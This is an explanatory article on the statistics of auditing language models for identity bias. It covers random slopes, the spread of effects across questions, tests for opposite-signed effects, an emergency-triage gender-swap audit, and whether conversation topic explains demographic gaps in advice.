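Barr and colleagues measured the consequences by simulating experiments in which 24 participants responded to 12 or 24 items under two conditions, with effects that varied between participants and between items. For each number of items, they generated 100,000 datasets with no average effect and 100,000 with a real one, and analysed them with different regressions. In the table, power is the rate at which each method detected the real effect after the researchers tightened its threshold to bring false alarms down to 5%.

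| Regression | False alarms, 12 items | False alarms, 24 items | Power, 12 items | Power, 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 53.1% |
| Random intercepts and slopes | 5.9% | 5.6% | 43.3% | 59.1% |

With intercepts only, nearly half of the tests found an effect that did not exist. Adding slopes brought this rate close to the intended 5%, with no loss of power in a fair comparison. These error rates don't apply directly to audits, because the simulated participants experienced both conditions and the intercepts-only models left out their slopes too. In an audit like Oxford's, each conversation belongs to one group, so only questions can have slopes for identity. The size of the problem also depends on how much the effects vary. The textbook chapter *Overly simple random effects structure in LMMs inflate Type I error* notes that no simulation can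 establish in general how many extra false positives to expect.

Omitting random slopes was common when Barr and colleagues wrote. They found 20 papers with mixed models in recent volumes of one psycholinguistics journal. Six used only random intercepts, without giving a reason, and six more did not describe their random effects.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) think Barr and colleagues' advice to include every slope the design allows goes too far. They agree that using intercepts alone can raise the false-alarm rate, but argue that fitting every possible slope can reduce statistical power. Complicated regressions also fail to converge more often. When that happens, Barr and colleagues suggest first dropping the correlation between intercepts and slopes, or even the intercepts, since the slopes are what protect against false alarms. An auditor interested in one identity effect has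 only one slope per question, and can estimate its spread well from 100 questions.

### Three sources of error

A formula shows how much each source of variation contributes. Suppose an auditor puts Q questions after each of n conversations from each group and records the probability of the counted answer. Each recorded probability is the sum of four parts:

- the typical probability for that question;
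- the effect d_q of identity on that question, if the conversation comes from the group under study;
- a general shift that the conversation causes in all the answers after it, with standard deviation w;
- answer noise, which is whatever remains, with standard deviation s.

The auditor averages over all questions and conversations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. The typical probabilities cancel because both groups get the same questions. Each of the other three parts leaves some error in the estimate.

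The effects d_q vary between questions with standard deviation t, so their average over Q questions has variance t²/Q. The answer noise averages out over Qn answers in each group, and there are two groups, which gives 2s²/(Qn). The general shift is the same for every question after a given conversation, so asking more questions doesn't reduce it. It averages out only over the n conversations in each group, which gives 2w²/n. Together,

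variance of the estimated average effect = t²/Q + 2s²/(Qn) + 2w²/n

Suppose a study has 100 questions and 1,000 conversations per group, with s = 0.10, w = 0.03 and t = 0.05. The estimated effect is 0.005, or half a percentage point. The z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error, and it must be above about 2 or below about −2 for the result to be significant.

| Sources of error included | Variance | Standard error | z | p-value |
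|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer noise | 0.0000002 | 0.04 points | 11.2 | Below 10⁻²⁷ |
| Answer noise and conversation shifts | 0.0000020 | 0.14 points | 3.5 | 0.0004 |
| Answer noise, conversation shifts and spread of effects | 0.0000270 | 0.52 points | 1.0 | 0.34 |

The estimate is half a point in every row, but the evidence for it looks overwhelming in the first row and there is hardly any in the last. The spread of effects contributes 93% of the total variance, even though effects typically differ from the average by only about five points. Ten times as many conversations would reduce the final standard error only from 0.52 to 0.50 points.

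The same figures give the false-alarm rate when identity has no average effect across the domain from which the auditor drew the 100 questions. If many auditors each drew a new list from that domain and allowed only for answer noise, about 87% would report a significant bias. If they also allowed for conversation shifts, about 59% would. Roughly half of the false results would favour each group, so auditors could report significant biases in opposite directions for the same model.

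Tamkin and colleagues averaged the differences and divided their standard deviation by √Q to get the standard error. This standard error includes the spread of effects and the answer noise, but not the conversation shifts, because a shift that moves every question equally doesn't make the differences vary. Their audit had no earlier conversations, so this omission didn't affect it. An auditor who reuses the same conversations for every question has to add the last term separately. If people supply several conversations each and these resemble each other, the effective sample size for that term is closer to the number of people than to the number of conversations.

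### These questions, or questions like them

The correct standard error depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Suppose a benefits agency has a chatbot that will answer questions about only 100 benefits, and tests it on all of them. The agency wants to know whether, across those 100 questions, the chatbot tells women less often than men that they qualify. The t²/Q term drops out because the test includes every question the claim covers, so the choice of questions adds no sampling error. The agency still has to allow for conversation shifts, since next month's users will be different people, so the middle row of the table applies. The first row is right only if conversations have no general effect on the answers.

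Suppose a researcher writes 100 medical questions and concludes that a model recommends care more often to women. Readers will take this as a claim about medical advice in general. Another researcher would have chosen other symptoms and found different effects, so the estimate's uncertainty needs to include the t²/Q term.

Psychologists have argued about this for half a century. Herbert H. Clark named the mistake in the title of a 1973 article, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers would, for example, show people a few dozen nouns and verbs and draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, but their statistics accounted only for variation between people. They treated the words as fixed when they should have treated them as a random sample. Forster and Dickinson later simulated the standard tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that the false-alarm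 rate was at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

Clark's article changed psycholinguistics, but other fields were slower to change. Social psychologists, for example, measured racial attitudes with photographs of particular African American and White faces. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) pointed out that researchers seldom accounted for the sampling of such stimuli, despite numerous warnings.

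Brain imaging studies had the same problem. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two possible titles for the same paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would choose the second title, but the usual statistics supported only the first. Of 100 randomly sampled imaging experiments, 63 used several stimuli in a way that clearly called for generalizing beyond them. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed a range of datasets and found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of them.

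Their simulations behaved much like the formula above. The inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli, because adding participants reduced the error from other sources but not the error from the stimuli. With moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for it reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Audits of language models can easily end up with many conversations and few questions, since conversations and repeated runs are easier to add than good questions. One remedy is to show different participants different stimuli. An auditor could likewise draw a new set of questions from a large pool for each conversation.

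Not everyone accepted that the problem always requires a special analysis. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, discuss designs that control for differences between items by matching or counterbalancing them. An identity audit already has this control because both groups get the same questions, so a question that always gets "yes" can't favour either group. This removes differences in the questions' typical answers, which the random intercept also handles, but identity can still have different effects on different questions.

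Yarkoni extended this argument in *The generalizability crisis* (2020), which holds that a statistical model has to match the scope of the verbal claim it supports. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalize over them. In an audit, the equivalents are the questions, their wording, the instructions about how to answer, and the language models. An audit of two models can describe those two, but it can hardly estimate how much models differ in general.

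A random slope accounts for chance in the choice of questions, as if the auditor had drawn them from a large pool of similar ones, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative list. If every medical question concerns a mild symptom, the coefficient and its interval describe only advice about mild symptoms. Near-duplicate questions are also a problem because they may add less information than unrelated ones would. Of Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decisions, for example, three are about approving a loan and two are about approving a mortgage.

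### The Oxford coefficients

Kearney and colleagues claim in their abstract that models apply different standards of care to people of different ethnicities and recommend lower salaries to non-White applicants. These claims are about whole domains, so by the reasoning above, the intervals around their bias coefficients should allow for the choice of questions. If the pooled regressions had no random slope for identity, as the methods section suggests, the published 95% intervals are probably too narrow for claims about medical advice or salaries in general. How much too narrow depends on how widely the effects vary across questions, which the paper does not report.

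The medical domain has 102 questions. If the effects of identity varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.1 log odds, the choice of questions alone would add a margin of error of about ±0.02 to each coefficient. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the margin would be about ±0.04. A coefficient near 0.10, the highest mark on the scales of the main charts, would remain significant in both cases. A coefficient of 0.02 would be doubtful in the first case and indistinguishable from zero in the second.

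In the benefits domain, each of the 50 benefits appears in two questions. If identity affects the answers to both similarly, the margin of error will be closer to the margin for 50 questions than to the margin for 100. The margin for 50 is about 1.4 times as wide.

It is harder to judge how the pooled regressions handle conversations. They have no term for the general shift caused by a conversation, and the researchers dropped the term for the user because its estimated variance was tiny. That suggests the shifts were small too, since they would have made some users' averages higher than others, but a regression that has trouble separating its terms can also produce a very small variance estimate. Neplenbroek and colleagues, who used other models, found large differences between individual conversations. If the shifts were also substantial in the Oxford data, leaving them out would matter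 most for the smallest groups. With w = 0.03, as in the example above, they would contribute a standard error of about 0.07 points to the comparison of women with men, but about 0.29 points to the comparison of non-binary users with men. Qwen3's lower rate of recommending care to non-binary users, which Kearney and colleagues call the strongest bias in the medical domain, was estimated from one of those small groups.

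The researchers could check most of this without running either model again. The regressions behind their sensitivity scores already estimated the effect of identity on each question. After reversing the signs where the direction coding requires it, they could average these estimates and calculate a standard error from the variation among them, as Tamkin and colleagues did. Resampling participants, keeping each person's conversations together, would show how much the average depends on who took part.

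## When the two scores disagree

A model can have a high sensitivity score but a bias coefficient of zero, or a clearly nonzero bias coefficient but a sensitivity score barely above the false-alarm rate. Four hypothetical models show how this happens. Each answers the same 100 questions after 1,000 conversations per group. Answers vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the estimated effect on each question has a standard error of about 0.0045. For simplicity, no conversation shifts the answers to all questions at once.

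| Model | Effect of identity on the probability of the counted answer | Average effect | Spread of effects | Expected sensitivity score, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 on every question | 0.02 | 0 | 99% |
| B | +0.10 on 50 questions, −0.10 on the other 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 100% |
| C | +0.40 on five questions, none on the other 95 | 0.02 | 0.087 | 10% |
| D | None | 0 | 0 | 5% |

A reader who saw only the average effects would conclude that A and C have the same mild bias and that B and D have none. A reader who saw only the sensitivity scores would conclude that A and B are about equally sensitive to identity. They might also dismiss C's score as mostly false alarms, although only about half of C's significant results are false alarms and the rest are the largest effects in the table.

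A Bonferroni correction would lower the expected scores to about 84% for A, 5% for C and almost zero for D, and leave B's at 100%. That would make it easier to tell C from D, but C would still appear far less sensitive than A.

The models also affect different people. Suppose 10,000 users from the group each ask about one symptom, with 100 users per symptom, and the counted answer is advice to see a doctor. Compared with reference users, model A advises about 200 more of them to see a doctor, two for each symptom. Model C also advises about 200 more, but all of them are among the 500 people who ask about five of the symptoms. Model B advises about 500 more people with some symptoms to see a doctor and about 500 fewer with others. If the second set of symptoms is more serious, the group could be much worse off even though the average effect is zero.

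The two scores together distinguish the four models here, but only because the audit is large. With 50 conversations per group, the standard error rises to 0.02 and A's expected score falls to 17%, while C's stays at 10%. Both models still have an average effect of 0.02. An auditor could then easily mistake a severe problem on five questions for a slight one on all of them, and would need to estimate the spread to tell them apart.

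### Estimating the spread

The estimated effects vary more than the true ones because each contains some noise. On average, this noise adds the squared standard error to their variance, so the auditor can subtract it:

estimated t² = variance of the estimated effects − average squared standard error

With 50 conversations per group, the standard error is 0.02, and its square is 0.0004. For model C, the variance of the estimated effects would be about 0.0080. Subtracting 0.0004 leaves 0.0076, whose square root is 0.087.

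| Model | Standard deviation of the estimated effects | Spread after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0 |
| B | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| D | 0.020 | 0 |

These are expected values, and a real audit's results would differ from them by chance. For models A and D, the subtraction would give a negative number about half the time, which auditors usually report as zero. In about one audit in 20, the estimated spread would be above 0.01 even though the true spread is zero.

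The subtraction can also remove too much, because the general shifts that conversations cause increase the standard errors but not the variation between questions. An auditor can avoid this by splitting the data:

1. Divide the people in each group at random into two halves, keeping each person's conversations together.
2. Estimate the effect of identity on every question separately in each half.
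3. Calculate the covariance between the two sets of estimates across the questions.

A question with an unusually large true effect tends to have a large estimate in both halves, but the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other. The covariance between the two halves' estimates therefore estimates t² without requiring standard errors.

### Why absolute differences are too large

Many auditors instead drop the plus and minus signs and average the sizes of the differences. This prevents opposite effects from cancelling, but it also prevents the noise from cancelling. If identity has no effect, the estimates are still a little above or below zero, and the average distance from zero is

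√(2/π) × standard error ≈ 0.8 × standard error

With 50 conversations per group, model D would appear to treat the two groups differently by 1.6 percentage points on an average question.

| Model | True average size of the effects | Expected average of the measured sizes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| D | 0 | 0.016 |

Noise hardly changes the figure for B because every effect there is five standard errors from zero. It matters most for C and D, where it turns 95 or 100 zeros into small positive numbers.

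This measure exaggerates differences most for small groups. Even if identity had no effect, the average absolute difference from men would be about 0.2 percentage points for women and 0.8 for non-binary people, given the group sizes in the PRISM dataset and the variation in answers seen here. The sensitivity score, however, tends to be too low for small groups.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same upward bias in common fairness metrics. In simulations, all six metrics they studied overstated how much a model's accuracy or error rate truly varies between groups of people. The six included the gap between the best and worst groups and the average absolute deviation from the mean.

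The exaggeration was greater when the researchers divided the same 5,000 people into more groups, because each group's result became noisier. A developer could therefore conclude that a model's accuracy varies more by language than by age only because the data cover more languages than age bands. Lum and colleagues warn that such errors may lead developers to sacrifice accuracy to fix a disparity that is negligible or doesn't exist. They recommend the subtraction described above, which they trace to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran.

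Lum and colleagues also found a problem with the bootstrap, which calculates confidence intervals by resampling the data many times. Each resample contains the noise in the original data plus new noise from the resampling, so subtracting the squared standard error once removes only part of this noise. In simulations of 100 groups with identical true performance, none of the 95% intervals with a single subtraction contained the true variance of zero. When they subtracted roughly twice as much, more than 99% did. An auditor who resamples people to get an interval for the spread of effects needs a similar adjustment.

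The correction can change whether groups appear to differ. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then compared how often it correctly identified high earners in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals showed clear variation between groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### Testing for effects in opposite directions

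The spread can be large even when no two effects have opposite signs. Model C's spread is more than four times its average effect, yet identity never lowers the probability of the counted answer.

Medical researchers face this problem when a treatment works better for some patients than for others. Gail and Simon (1985) distinguished two cases. In a non-crossover interaction, the benefit varies in size but always favours the same treatment. In a qualitative or crossover interaction, one treatment is better for some patients and the alternative is better for others, which often matters more to doctors. Their test for the second case works like this:

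1. Divide each estimated effect by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the positive effects, then separately for the negative ones.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums.
4. Reject the hypothesis that no two true effects have opposite signs if this sum is larger than chance could plausibly produce.

The smaller sum measures how far the estimates are from the nearest set of effects without opposite signs, as *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) explains. To calculate the p-value for k effects, take each h from 1 to k − 1, multiply the two probabilities below, and add up the results:

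P(h heads in k − 1 fair coin tosses) × P(sum of h squared standard normal variables exceeds the smaller sum)

The coin tosses represent the worst case for false alarms, in which one true effect is very large and all the others are zero. Each of these zero effects then has a 50% chance of appearing to have the opposite sign from the large one.

Held, in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, supplies computer code for the test and an example with four groups of patients:

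| Estimated effect | Standard error | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|
| +0.163 | 0.0788 | 4.28 |
| −0.114 | 0.0689 | 2.74 |
| −0.047 | 0.0614 | 0.59 |
| −0.151 | 0.0547 | 7.62 |

The positive sum is 4.28 and the negative sum is 10.94. The smaller sum gives a p-value of 0.088, so the evidence for opposite effects is not statistically significant. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports the same p-value for Gail and Simon's original data, but a newer test gives 0.040.

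The Gail-Simon test is poorly suited to finding a few exceptions on a long list of questions. With 100 questions, the smaller sum has to exceed about 69 for a significant result. Model B would easily exceed that. But suppose identity raises the probability of the counted answer by 0.02 on 99 questions and lowers it by 0.02 on the other one. With 1,000 conversations per group, the smaller sum would come from that one question and be only about 20. The question's own p-value would be about 0.000008, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction.

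In simulations from *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024), the test performed well with 20 subgroups but lost power with 50. Tests for opposite signs also generally had much less power than tests for any variation. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) proposes more powerful alternatives, which set aside the effects that clearly point the other way before looking for exceptions. A simple option for auditors is to test every question for a positive effect and again for a negative one, with a Bonferroni correction each time. If each set of tests yields at least one significant result, identity has effects in both directions.

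All these tests depend on which answer to each question is coded as positive. Reversing that coding for the 50 questions with negative effects would give model B an effect of +0.10 on every question. Medical trials rarely have this problem because doctors usually agree which outcome is better for the patient.

### The same problem in employment audits

Economists have used these methods on employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, usually with eight applications per job, and varied the applicants' names, ages and other characteristics. They recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

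For each company, they estimated the gap in contact rates between two groups of applicants. They calculated the spread of these gaps by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates, as above.

| Comparison | Average gap in contact rate | Spread between companies |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names | 1.9 points |
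| Male and female names | About zero | 2.7 points |
| Applicants under and over 40 | 0.6 points in favour of younger applicants | 1.0 point |

Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied more between companies for gender than for race, although an audit that reported only averages would have found no gender discrimination. They rejected the hypothesis that no company discriminated against men (p < 0.01) and, less decisively, the hypothesis that none discriminated against women (p = 0.05). Companies tended to favour women for jobs dealing with customers and men for jobs requiring manual skills. For race, Kline and colleagues found no evidence that any company favoured Black applicants, so the companies appeared to differ only in how strongly they favoured white ones.

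The researchers also checked the spread by splitting the data. Most companies received applications in five waves over about a year and a half. The covariance between waves gave a spread of 2.9 points for gender, and the covariance between US states gave 2.7. The companies' gaps therefore persisted across time and place.

Even so, it was hard to tell which companies discriminated by gender. With the false discovery rate held to 5%, the researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, but only one that discriminated against men and none against women. An auditor of a language model may likewise have strong evidence that effects vary between questions without knowing which questions are affected.

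In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) sorted 97 companies into four grades for racial discrimination to rank them fairly despite this uncertainty. They gave two companies different grades only when the evidence was strong enough, and expected about 5% of all pairs to end up in the wrong order. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants an estimated 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very little bias. An auditor could grade questions the same way instead of publishing a ranking whose top places are partly due to noise.

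### A gender swap in emergency triage

The two kinds of measure gave very different results in an audit of language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) took real records from a Boston hospital, added an invented first name to each, and made a copy of each that changed only the patient's name and gender, for example from "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "DeShawn, 59-year-old male". The models assigned each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale widely used in US hospitals. The identity cue described the patient, not the model's user.

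The researchers tested five models on 9,346 pairs at temperature 0. They reported how often the two levels differed, and the ratio of cases where the woman got the less urgent level to cases where the man did. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
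| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) |

DeepSeek and Gemini rated women as less urgent more often than they did men. Nemotron rated men as less urgent slightly more often. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral showed no clear overall direction.

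DeepSeek and Mistral have nearly the same flip rate, but DeepSeek's changes went against women about twice as often as against men, while Mistral's were split almost evenly. Judged by flip rate alone, only Nemotron stands out, and the other four models look much alike.

The ratio can also mislead, because it leaves out how often the level changes. Nemotron and Mistral both have a ratio of 0.92, but subtracting one middle column from the other gives a net disadvantage for men of 1.8 percentage points with Nemotron and only 0.5 with Mistral. Nemotron's net disadvantage for men is about as large as Gemini's for women.

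Every model would have passed a comparison of overall rates. Before the audit, Young and Matthews decided to accept a gap of less than five percentage points between how often women and men got level 1 or 2. DeepSeek had the largest gap, at 2.4 points.

DeepSeek's bias was much stronger for some complaints than for others. Among patients with chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.1. For psychiatric complaints, the ratio was 1.45. GPT-4.1-Nano was nearly balanced overall, but this may also hide opposite effects in different age groups. Its ratio was 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 44, 1.16 for those aged 45 to 64, and 1.68 for those aged 65 and over. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures. If each age group supplied about a third of the changes, the bias against older women would be clearly statistically significant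 and the bias against younger men borderline.

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models reacted to gender more than random variation could explain, because every flip rate exceeded a 5% threshold set in advance. But they measured a rerun baseline only for Gemini, where two of 499 repeated prompts (0.4%) got a different level. Another part of their audit suggests that some other models' baselines were far above 5%. In that part, they repeated the test after removing the patient's name, age and gender. The two descriptions in each pair had differed only in name and gender, so they should then have been identical, and any remaining changes would be run-to-run variation.

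| Model | Flip rate with name, age and gender | Flip rate without them | Ratio without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Removing the patient's details may itself make a model more or less consistent, so these are imperfect baselines. Still, they give little reason to think that gender caused most of the changes in DeepSeek's, Mistral's or Nemotron's ratings. For DeepSeek, the evidence of bias is the direction of the changes, which went from evenly split to about two to one against women when the model was given the patient's gender. A real bias of a few percentage points hardly raises the flip rate.

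Gemini is the closest real counterpart to model B. It almost always repeated its ratings for identical prompts, so the swap must have caused nearly all of the changes behind its 11.7% score. Most of those changes cancelled out, leaving women with a net disadvantage of only 1.7 points. Some of the changes may be reactions to a different first name, regardless of the gender it suggests.

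## What an identity cue carries besides identity

An auditor who uses only one name per group can't tell whether the name or the group changed the answer, so Young and Matthews used two names for each group in a later audit of pain treatment. Other cues change more of the prompt than a name does. A dialect changes the grammar of the question, and an earlier conversation adds a hundred words or more on some subject.

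Anything the groups' prompts have in common, such as extra length, cancels out when the auditor compares the groups. Any difference between the prompts raises the sensitivity score if it changes the answers in any direction, and also shifts the bias coefficient if it changes them in a consistent direction.

### The Oxford evaluation repeated

Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models 50 questions from each Oxford domain after the 8,011 PRISM conversations and after 26,521 English conversations that 1,220 people in India and the United States held with a Llama model, taken from the Community Alignment Dataset. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and compared users by up to 11 characteristics, including education, marital status and familiarity with chatbots. Of 240 tests, 108 (45%) were significant after correction for multiple testing.

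The differences behind these results were small. This table adds the salary gaps to the yes/no figures given earlier:

| Comparison | Recommended salary | Yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most distinct groups, average of the significant gaps | $360 | 0.75 to 2.52 percentage points, depending on the domain |
| Most distinct groups, largest gap | $571 | 4.92 points, or 2.5 questions out of 50 |
| Individual conversations, largest gap | $20,000 | 50 points |

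A gap of $360 is 0.4% of a $90,000 salary. The typical difference is probably smaller, because this figure compares the highest group with the lowest and leaves out gaps that were not significant. Having any conversation before the question changed the answers much more than the user's group did.

But the figure of 2.5 questions is a net difference, because it comes from averages over the 50 answers in each domain. If ten answers changed in one direction and eight in the other, the net difference would be two questions, although 18 answers had changed. The reproduction therefore supports the view that the average biases are small, but it can't show whether the Oxford sensitivity scores also reflect small effects.

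The researchers also told Llama and Qwen to reflect on potential biases and give fair advice. On political questions after PRISM conversations, the number of significant differences fell from 13 to 1, but the average gap between the most distinct groups fell only from 0.73 to 0.60 percentage points. Counting significant results would therefore overstate how much the instruction reduced the bias. On benefits questions, the count stayed at 10 and the average gap rose from 2.17 to 2.47 points.

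### Whether the models could tell who the users were

The Oxford paper attributed differences in advice to the models' hidden inferences about users. To test whether such inferences are possible, Neplenbroek and colleagues showed PRISM conversations to a larger model, Kimi K2.6, and asked it to guess seven characteristics of each user. It answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations. The table compares its percentage of correct guesses with those of two simple strategies.

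| Characteristic | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

Kimi beat the strategy of always guessing the largest group on only two attributes, English proficiency and gender. It guessed "male", "White" and "18–34 years old" too often, and never guessed that anyone was 55 or over. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, and it might have done better with it on.

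A model can learn something about the user and still guess their identity no better than the largest-group strategy does. About 8% of PRISM participants are Black. If something in a conversation raised the probability that the user was Black to 30%, "White" could still be the best single guess. The model's guesses would then be no more accurate than before, but the new information could still affect its advice.

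The researchers therefore also tested Gemma and Llama with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a user's group from a model's internal activations. For two equally common groups, such as men and women, the best scores were around 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With all groups included, the best scores were around 0.40. So the activations contain some information about identity, though not much. As Yan, Wu and Le (2026) point out in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, a successful probe doesn't show that the information affects the model's answers.

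### What the conversations were about

If the models are poor at recognizing groups, something else must explain most of the variation between conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured many features of each conversation, including its topic, emotions, politeness, readability and length. They then used these features and the users' characteristics to predict the average answer in each domain. Because many of the predictors overlap, they used ElasticNet, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

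Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁ Σ|β| + λ₂ Σβ²

Here y is the average answer after a conversation and ŷ is the prediction. The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ shrink the coefficients, some of them to zero.

Conversation topic was generally the best predictor of the models' answers. For Llama's salary recommendations in the Community Alignment Dataset, the regression explained 77.5% of the variance. The largest topic coefficient was $4,221, compared with $85 for the largest demographic coefficient. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about budget travel or job hunting led to lower ones. Users who had discussed racism or the plot of *The Handmaid's Tale* got more liberal political answers. The effects on legal advice depended on the model. Talking about abortion led to more favourable answers from Gemma and less favourable ones from Qwen.

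The evidence from PRISM is weaker. Llama's largest salary coefficients there were $1,448 for a topic and $117 for a demographic characteristic, but Qwen's were $67 and $54. One reason may be that PRISM has only 22 broad topics, and 30% of its conversations aren't assigned to any of them. In the other dataset, most conversations began with one of 560 prepared opening messages, which served as the topics.

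A simpler comparison used pairs of PRISM users. For Gemma, this was the average difference between the salaries recommended to two people:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A different topic added $184 or $173, while a different group added only $14 or $3. However, like the flip rate, this measure is not very sensitive to a small consistent gap between groups. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a real gap of $360 would add only about $28. Variances give a fairer comparison. On the same assumption, a different topic raises the variance of the difference by about a quarter, and a different group raises it by less than 2%. Topic therefore matters much more than group, but most of the variation comes from something else, since two people in the same group with the same topic still got salaries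 almost $1,500 apart.

### From topics to gaps between groups

A topic that strongly affects the answers can still contribute little to the gap between groups, because groups differ only in how often they bring it up. Let s_k be the share of a group's conversations that are about topic k, and m_k the average answer after those conversations. The gap between a group and the reference group has two parts:

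gap = Σ [s_k(group) − s_k(reference)] × m_k(reference) + Σ s_k(group) × [m_k(group) − m_k(reference)]

The first sum is the part of the gap due to different topics, and the second is the part that remains when people discuss the same topic. Suppose a model recommends $88,000 after conversations about job hunting and $90,000 after all others, whatever the user's age. If job hunting makes up 20% of younger users' conversations and 10% of older users', the average recommendation will be $200 lower for younger users. If recommendations for younger users were also $100 lower after conversations on the same topic, the gap would be $300, and two-thirds of it would be due to topic.

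Neplenbroek and colleagues found several patterns of this kind. Younger PRISM users talked more about job hunting and got slightly lower salary recommendations. Kearney and colleagues, who tested other models, found lower recommendations for older users. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often, and these topics predicted more liberal answers. People in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and for some reason this made the models more likely to recommend a doctor.

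The researchers fitted the regressions with and without topic to estimate how much of the identity effects was due to it. Including topic reduced the influence of the demographic characteristics by 14.4%, the average of the median changes across models, domains and datasets. By this measure, about 86% of the demographic influence remained, although the paper's introduction calls topics "the primary driver of demographic bias".

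The reduction was also smaller for PRISM, where users chose their own topics (about 7% on average), than for the Community Alignment Dataset, where most users were assigned an opening message at random (about 20%). Random assignment should keep topics from standing in for identity, so part of the reduction probably has another cause, such as the way ElasticNet shrinks weak predictors when stronger ones are available. However, the regressions without topic still included word counts that partly capture the subject of a conversation, and PRISM's topics are very broad, both of which would make the 7% too low. So although there is strong evidence that topic affects individual answers, there is still little evidence that it explains the gaps between groups.

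Other work suggests that topic isn't the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to write sets of conversations on the same topics but with different hints about the user, such as foods, hobbies or a Kwanzaa celebration. They asked five small models to recommend films. Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations of all five models, compared with neutral conversations, while hints that the user was White had no significant effect on any of them. The hints were much denser than in most real conversations, though, and a model may reasonably use someone's interests to choose a film. The models could also have reacted to the mention of Kwanzaa without inferring the user's race.

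### Whether a gap due to topic is still a disparity

Suppose women get more liberal answers to factual questions only because they talk more about gender earlier in the conversation. A man who had the same conversation would get the same answers, so the model isn't reacting to the user's gender. But women would still, on average, get more liberal answers than men to the same factual questions.

Under Kusner and colleagues' standard of counterfactual fairness, this would be unfair if gender influences what people talk about. Topic could play the same part as car colour in their insurance example. Neplenbroek and colleagues also argue that indirect disparities matter because they change the advice people get and are hard to notice, though how much they matter depends on the application.

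A more direct objection applies to the Oxford questions, because a chat about pets is no better a reason than the user's gender to change advice about insomnia. Changing the advice because of the topic is a fault even if it harms every group equally, and the effect on one person can be far larger than the average gap between groups. Some cases are less clear, such as when a user who has mentioned being short of money might want a cautious salary figure that is less likely to put off an employer.

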